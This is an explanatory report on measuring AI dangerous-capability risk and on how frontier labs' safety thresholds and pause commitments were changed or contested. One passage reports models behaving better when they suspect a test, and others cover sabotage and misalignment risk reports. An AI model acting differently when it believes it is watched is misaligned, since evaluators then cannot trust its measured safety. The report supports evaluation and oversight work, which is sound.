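All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and measure what the evaluator cares about. Independence often fails because testers write many prompts from a few templates. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. Under the standard correction that Kaur describes, the 300 prompts provide only about as much information as 88 independent ones. Even a million prompts from those 12 templates would provide no more information than 120 independent ones.

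Other errors bias the result itself. With 300 harmful outputs in 30,000 independent trials, the interval would shrink to about 0.9% to 1.1%, and the model would pass a 2% threshold under every rule. But the interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test is flawed in one of the following ways, the extra trials make the evaluator more confident in a wrong result.

A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get it to show what it can do. They may have written a poor prompt or withheld a tool that criminals would give it. Repeating the poor prompt 3,000 times won't show which explanation is right. It is better to try the same method on a model known to have the skill. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure against a new model then favours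 "safe" by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence. These rates are illustrative. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their methods work on them. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has also run only one trial.

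*Tests unlike real use.* Suppose 5% of real requests are of a kind that the test leaves out, and the model responds harmfully to 20% of them. If its rate on the other 95% is 1%, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

which is almost twice the measured rate. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This doesn't show that the tests are bad at representing attackers. The messages came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

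A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, suspicion affected a choice in 43% of transcripts. If suspicion made a model behave perfectly in that share of trials, and its measured failure rate was 1%, its failure rate in the other trials would be 1.75%. If the share were 90%, that rate would be 10%. Suspicion could also raise the measured rate, for example if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game. Evaluators need to compare the model's behaviour with and without suspicion, because running more trials of the same kind would not remove the bias.

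A guard band can cover such errors only if someone knows roughly how large they are. A developer with records of real use can compare them with earlier test results and set the band accordingly. Before a first release, or for harms that nobody has yet seen, the size of the band is mostly a guess.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology shows how hard it can be to reach a verdict. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous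 requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which together model the work of building a virus. The scientists who scored the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI having any effect between cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter and multiplying them by about 2.6.

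Suppose the threshold is the amount by which AI may multiply a novice's chance of success:

| Threshold | Estimate rule | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no increase) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2 (double) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 (triple) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The trial supports the conclusion that AI didn't triple the chance of success for people like these, under these conditions. It doesn't support the conclusion that AI gives novices no help, or that it gives them dangerous help, and failing the strict rule isn't evidence of dangerous help. A model crosses the Berkeley center's proposed threshold for weapons if it is "substantially" more useful than the internet and other existing sources. On this evidence, these models stay below the threshold if "substantially" means three times as useful, but the trial can't settle whether they do if it means one and a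 half times.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this result, the models would fail the estimate rule at a threshold of 1. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

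The intervals are wide mainly because few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate.

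A larger sample would not have removed doubts about the trial's validity. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, explains in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial measures a model's ability together with people's skill at using it. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. More practised users might have done better. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so success in it doesn't show that someone could carry out the whole project.

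An on-screen test gave a much clearer answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If the threshold were a doubling of the odds, AI would fail under every rule. The two results are compatible because answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills. An evaluator who wants one verdict has to decide which test better represents the harm, and the laboratory test is closer to building a weapon.

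The evidence was useful even without a verdict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Righetti adds that the result caused several people to lower their estimates somewhat.

The trial also became outdated quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so some failures that seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill may have been caused by the AI. A regulator in late 2026 could use the trial to question whether high scores on biology benchmarks prove that novices can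 do the work, but not to judge a current model safe.

A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. This would work for a model whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, because a trial that found a danger six months later would come too late.

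## How arbitrary and contested thresholds fail in use

A decision rule needs a threshold that stays in place and a test that nobody has shaped to fit it. Neither is certain when the threshold rests on little more than judgement and the organisation that set it would pay for crossing it. Such thresholds tend to fail in six ways:

| Failure | Sign to look for |
| --- | --- |
| The threshold moves as results approach it | New, looser wording around the time a model comes close |
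| The developer tunes the test to stay under the threshold | Outsiders get much higher scores from the same model |
| The developer doesn't declare a crossing because it would be costly | Repeated statements that a crossing is hard to rule out, or disputes about what the wording means |
| People read a pass as proof of safety | Nobody lists what the test left out |
| Near-identical results get opposite verdicts | A small change in the analysis reverses the verdict |
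| Risks without a threshold drop from view | A known danger has no section in the report |

### Moved thresholds

The clearest case is xAI, whose draft safety framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which records this sequence, also notes that the final version dropped the draft's commitment to have outside teams test xAI's safeguards. The final framework kept some numerical thresholds, but the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that they covered few risks and that xAI had not specified what would happen if a model crossed one.

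Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into a single general definition. Making a threshold vaguer can protect a developer as much as raising it would, because outsiders can't show that a model has crossed a threshold that isn't clearly defined.

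A company may have a good reason to move a threshold, for example if it learns that the old one measured the wrong thing. Outsiders can't tell whether it has such a reason or is just weakening its commitment unless it explains the change, and the framework study found no clear justification for several of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The timing of a change can also help outsiders judge the reason for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model's crossing it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. In practice, he expects the leading labs to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model crosses, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one.

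### Tuned tests and undeclared crossings

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer deliberately weakening a dangerous-capability test to keep a model under a threshold. Deliberate weakening would be hard to prove, since a careless test and a rigged one can look the same. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its tests in one domain were also not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. The company considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. The disclosure, which it keeps on the policy's update page (Anthropic (2026)), counts in its favour.

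A developer could tune a test without doing anything that looks dishonest. Suppose a borderline model would cross the threshold under 40% of the reasonable ways to run the test. A developer that picks one way in advance has a 40% chance of reporting a crossing. One that tries five ways and reports the lowest score will report a crossing only if all five scores are above the threshold, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if the results are independent.

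Developers have a motive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed when doing so would be expensive. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring crossings because a declaration would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

One threshold in the old policy, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new policy without the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic hid a crossing. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every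 model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and these covered much of what a crossing would have required. But when a developer finds that a model falls just short of a threshold and then drops the threshold, outsiders can't tell from those events whether the developer was honest.

When critics questioned whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, the company replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, so on its reading, whether they apply depends on an ability it says it has no robust way to test. modelrepublic reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear, and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a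 release.

A developer can also avoid the problem by setting the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it soon. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but judged that the company's trigger for taking precautions was too high.

### What a pass leaves out

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that its models were unlikely to help anyone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, partly because classifiers block dangerous requests. thezvi criticised much else in the report but accepted this argument. At the time, the classifiers had been off for nine months on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and give feedback.

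A Russian news item, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), gives the details from the company's next report. A setting meant only for staff had turned off blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached Anthropic's monitoring systems. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. When Anthropic later had a model search them, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from the company's own teams, and found no clear malicious use. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Its favourable verdict therefore applied only to the routes it considered, and readers could not know that a large one was missing.

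No two near-identical frontier models appear to have received opposite release verdicts because of a threshold. In the nearest case, Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about a single model. It first ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, then acknowledged a day after the release, based on forecasts, that the model had.

Cybersecurity is the best example of a risk without a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. thezvi objected that OpenAI and Google both treat cyberattacks as a core threat, and suggested that each Risk Report include a section on "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two explaining each.

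Yet Anthropic still paid attention to cybersecurity risk. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that in April 2026 the company gave its new Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because of the model's skill at exposing security flaws. One of Anthropic's most consequential release decisions of the year concerned a danger for which its policy had no threshold. The company also still publishes cybersecurity results for its models, but it left out an overall risk verdict that outsiders could check.

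Defining a threat narrowly can also leave out risks. Anthropic's August report covers only harm that AI systems cause on purpose, not sloppy code or honest mistakes. thezvi argues that most of the damage in the events leading up to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental, including damage to a training process, and that a report limited to intentional harm would miss it.

### An if-then policy

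Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy consisted of *if-then* commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly for later, when it hoped to know more about what such models could do.

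Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. But as Williams and Freund recount, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

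In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand, just as it was applying ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The company called the revision minor.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy:

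| | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied pause | No commitment to pause |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Start from strong safeguards, with the option of lowering them | Start from weaker ones, and strengthen them if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Safeguards specified in advance | For two levels beyond current capabilities | For the next level only |
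| Next threshold for AI research | Could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Overall judgement | No regular report on total risk | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it committed to keeping ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. Many stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals with target dates, and grades itself on them.

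### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The first of three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement of version 3.0 was a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected its thresholds to mark clear moments when it could show governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. Instead, models approached the thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had passed them. In biology, models did well enough on quick tests that Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial Anthropic supported did not settle the matter either.

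The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving more weight to competition and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to build the stricter safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said the security needed against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

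These reasons stem from a *collective action problem*, in which each party would be better off if all held back, but loses out if it holds back alone. Anthropic argued that a responsible developer that pauses while others continue falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

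The ambiguity supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. When the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the model had and added the safeguards. The threshold therefore worked inside the company despite the uncertainty, but it didn't persuade others, who had no reason to act on "we can't rule it out". Caution is harder at higher levels, because a company can easily add a classifier on uncertain evidence but could lose its competitive position if it stopped development.

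Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, also defended the change. According to thezvi and to Williams and Freund, he considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. The policy was meant to push the company to build safeguards, to try out practices that others could copy and to create a shared understanding of the risks, and he thinks the new version still does this. He stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. He also sees an advantage in Risk Reports that can't block anything, since their authors have less reason to slant the findings.

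The August report partly supports that last point. In it, Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and several training mistakes that it could have kept to itself. thezvi, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, admitted being wrong. A company may well be more candid in a report that can't block a release, but the candour is worth less if the company doesn't have to act on what it discloses.

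### What the critics said

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to like it better. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a long report that finds the risk too high and justifies the release anyway would draw much less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

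They still prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and followed it, falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used its exit when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and explain why. They favour this third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They do want more commitments that are not very burdensome, such as requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability.

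thezvi is less forgiving. People made important decisions, in this telling, because they believed Anthropic's promises, and breaking them makes later agreements between labs and governments harder to reach. The new policy asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. thezvi asks whether anyone would trust xAI or Meta to judge their own arguments this way, while conceding that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could abuse it.

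Thezvi also objects that a company that drops its promise to pause may become unable to pause, even if it later wants to. While the promise stands, the company has to keep a pause practical, for example in its contracts and finances.

thezvi also finds the new threshold for AI research too far away. By a rough estimate that thezvi got from Opus 4.6, that model would have sped up progress by about 9%, while the threshold is 100%. Anthropic has no intermediate threshold at which it must do more. The safeguards planned for the threshold itself deal mainly with misuse and with dangerous goals that a model already has, and thezvi sees little in them about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

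The two criticisms differ mainly in their baseline. Williams and Freund compare the policy with what Anthropic would probably have done under the old text, and by that standard little has been lost. But thezvi compares it with what the old text led people to expect, which was a commitment that many relied on and that lasted only until it became burdensome.

### What the Risk Reports concluded

The reports and the documents that update them still contain assessments:

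| Date | Subject | Anthropic's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, overall | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Alignment risk from Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated AI research | Low, with less confidence than before |

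In April, Anthropic added that the errors it had made would show too little rigour if its models were more capable, and that it needed to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. The security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four threats, misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons, became more serious without rising above "low". The change for weapons followed the discovery of the classifier gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure about automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, was for internal use only.

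Outside review has been partial. Version 3.0 required it only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could replace top research teams in fields important to international security. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request a review, but the Trust did not use that power for the August report. METR reviewed parts of the company's risk reporting and doubted some of the methods, but accepted that the risk was low.

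Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal documents. The model called the report mostly candid but raised three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A developer's own model isn't an independent reviewer, but these objections were more specific than many that outsiders have been able to make.

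Each Risk Report ends by judging whether the benefits of a release justify the risk, but the policy doesn't specify which judgement would stop one. If Anthropic relies heavily on arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals already create, its board and the Trust must approve the report, so somebody besides the chief executive can object. Readers can check the reasoning in a report, but they can't work out in advance what the company will do.

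Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, just before its share offering. This was apparently the part on automated research. Under version 3.0, crossing that threshold committed the company to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap, not to stopping. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed based on a forecast, although its measurements would have allowed it to wait. That fits its claim that declarations are more honest when the consequences are milder, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose.

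The same month, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards, not to any incident. A company can evidently slow down without a rule that forces it to, but outsiders could not have predicted this delay from the policy and would have had no grounds to complain if it had never happened.

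### Grading twelve frameworks

The framework study also graded all twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard). One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

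| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating | Treating | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
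| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would reach 75%. Other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could copy them. In analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, it would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do that part well.

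Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a team to find and add new categories of risk, and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

The grades depend on how the criteria are weighted. The study gives the four areas equal weight, and the weights within each area reflect its authors' own view of what matters. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, but if analysis and evaluation counted double, OpenAI would lead by about 32.2% to 31.6%. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that its authors' organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

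The study also measures what companies wrote, not what they do or whether their thresholds are any good. A framework could score well on that criterion by clearly defining a threshold that no dangerous model would ever reach. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the loss of the implied pause. The low scores are much stronger evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to these documents than they are of which company is safest.

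### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

According to a photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* (September 2026), nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then changed them under competitive pressure. The caption gives no source, and no study with that finding has turned up.

The parts of the caption's claim do appear separately. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranked nine companies, and its reviewers used the phrase "moving the goalposts" about four of them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The number 12 matches the number of companies with published frameworks in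 METR's 2025 survey of what those frameworks have in common. Nine of those 12 were new since METR's previous survey. The caption may have combined some of these figures, but that is a guess.

The documented record is smaller but still serious. It covers the four companies that weakened their pauses and xAI, which dropped its draft capability thresholds. These five of the 12 companies include the developers of most of the leading American models. Weakening a pause differs from moving a threshold because it leaves the threshold in place but changes what happens when a model crosses it.

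### The case for imperfect thresholds

Anthropic's own review of its policy gives the best evidence that a flawed threshold can still do good. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found it could run them at a reasonable cost. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added classifiers of the same kind. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then made frameworks part of their rules. A company is likely to judge its own influence generously, and some of this might have happened anyway. But Anthropic did build the classifiers, and the threshold gave its staff a deadline for doing so.

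Thresholds have also bound other companies, as OpenAI's partial pause on Astra showed. But companies can also act on goals that have no threshold. Anthropic's roadmap set a goal of building a system that would attack its own biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026. So a public target may be enough for work that a company already wants to do. A threshold matters more when a safeguard would delay a product, and Anthropic's experience there is not reassuring, since it gave up the pause before it had lost anything by it.

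A published threshold also makes it visible when a company retreats from it. Critics could compare Grok 4 with xAI's thresholds only because xAI had put them in writing. Anthropic also keeps its old policies online, marks the changes in most new versions and explains its reasons. The framework study treats its account of version 3.0 as an example for others. Retreats have drawn criticism but few penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks have "weak teeth". It urged Anthropic to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0, but still ranked the company first, with a C+.

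## Reporting safety without a verdict

An evaluator with no threshold worth applying can still write a report that helps somebody else decide. Readers with different limits should each be able to apply their own. For the invented test with 3 harmful outputs in 300 trials, the report might read:

> Testers wrote 300 separate requests in English for help with fraud and sent them to the model with its usual safeguards on. Three answers met the published definition of harmful (1%; 95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%). The previous model gave six harmful answers to the same requests, a difference that chance could easily produce. The testers did not try other languages, long conversations or attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The result applies to the 1 October version, and an update could change it.

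Counts are more useful than percentages. If one team finds 3 harmful answers in 300 requests and another finds 1 in 200 similar requests, a reader can combine the results into 4 in 500, which isn't possible from 1% and 0.5% alone.

The comparison with the previous model works because both models received the same requests. The warning about chance is also necessary, because a gap at least as wide as six to three would appear about half the time even if the two models were equally likely to answer harmfully.

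Omissions should be stated specifically. A bank that learns that nobody tested adaptive attackers knows what to test next, which it could not learn from "further research is needed." The conditions matter because of the gap between benchmark results and real use, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

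### Words that carry a verdict

The same test could also produce either of these summaries:

| Slant | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Reassuring | In rigorous testing the model proved robust. Only 1% of its answers were harmful, half the rate of its predecessor. |
| Alarming | The model still helps fraudsters. Its failure rate could be close to 3%, or 29,000 harmful answers per million requests. |

Every number in the table is correct. But "only" implies that 1% is too low to worry about, and "still" implies that the rate ought to be zero by now. "Robust" means the model withstands enough, without saying how much is enough. "Half the rate" leaves out the role of chance. The 29,000 figure comes from the top of the interval and the assumption that all one million requests ask for help with fraud.

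A writer can usually replace a loaded word with the measurement behind it. "Robust" might become "withstood seven hours of attack by experts". "Significant" can mean that chance is an unlikely explanation or that the effect is large, so the writer should say which. If "low" is somebody else's rating, the report should say whose. To check a sentence, the writer can ask whether a reader who would accept a 0.1% failure rate and one who would accept 5% could both agree with it. They could both agree with "3 in 300", but not with "only 1%".

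### Direction and speed of change

Decision-makers often want more than a bare result. An evaluator can help them without deciding how much harm is acceptable, by reporting how fast the result is changing, how far it is from published thresholds, or which of several possible limits it meets.

The European Union's statistics office reports change in this way. It monitors the EU's progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that the United Nations adopted in 2015, using 102 indicators such as road deaths and recycling. Eurostat's *Sustainable development in the European Union* (2026) lists numerical policy targets for 27 of them. For an indicator without a target, Eurostat calculates the average growth per year from the first and last values:

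growth = (last value / first value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

For an indicator with a target, it also calculates the growth needed to reach the target on time, by putting the target value and target year into the same formula. It then divides the actual growth by the required growth. The results fall into these categories:

| No target: growth per year in the desired direction | Eurostat's label | Target: actual growth as a share of required growth | Eurostat's label |
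| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | Significant progress | 95% or more | On track |
| Above 0.1% but below 1% | Moderate progress | 60% to just under 95% | Moderate progress |
| −0.1% to 0.1% | No progress | (no such category) | |
| Below −0.1% but above −1% | Moderate movement away | 0% to just under 60% | Insufficient progress |
| −1% or worse | Significant movement away | Below 0% | Movement away |

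The two methods can result in very different labels for the same change. The EU wants to halve road deaths between 2019 and 2030, which requires a fall of about 6.1% a year. If deaths fell by 3% a year, about 49% of the required pace, Eurostat would call it insufficient progress. Without a target, the same fall would count as significant progress.

The cut-offs are therefore reference points too. Eurostat chose 1% because it is easy to communicate, picks out real movement and puts enough indicators in every category, and because it had already used the figure for more than 15 years. These are sensible reasons for a statistics office, but none of them concerns how much progress Europe needs, and Eurostat warns readers not to confuse the cut-off with the EU's ambitions. It also says that its method measures movement over time, not whether the present level is sustainable, so a chatbot whose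 rate of harmful answers fell from 60% to 50% in a year would earn the best label.

The 1% cut-off would be nearly useless for AI because almost every indicator would land in the top or bottom category. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months, which is growth of about 180% a year. The formula also cannot be used if the first model had no failures, because it would divide by zero.

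The starting point can also decide the result. Eurostat uses 2019 instead of 2020 as the base year for its latest short-term trends because the pandemic distorted many 2020 figures. Mythos 5.2 uses outside credentials or files 92% less often than Mythos 5, but only 6% less often than Opus 5.5. An evaluator should choose the starting model before seeing the results, or show the results for every model in between.

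Leaving out the categories avoids having to choose cut-offs. The AI Security Institute did this when it reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Readers learn the direction and size of the change and can decide whether a shorter gap is welcome competition or a security problem.

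### Distance to published thresholds

An evaluator can also place a result beside thresholds that others have published, without endorsing any of them. Anthropic's estimate that AI had multiplied the pace of its research progress by 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, shows how far this gets:

| Published threshold for AI research | Distance from 1.88 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI | 0.12 below, with the threshold inside the interval |
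| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (since dropped): twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, as an example | Roughly the same, if the two companies measure progress alike |
| Google DeepMind, current: substantially faster than historical rates | Unknown, because "substantially" has no number |
| OpenAI, High: like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Unknown, because it measures help to researchers instead of speed |

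The table gives no verdict, but it shows that most of these thresholds are too vague for an outsider to measure how far a system is from them. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which an evaluator could use in the same kind of table.

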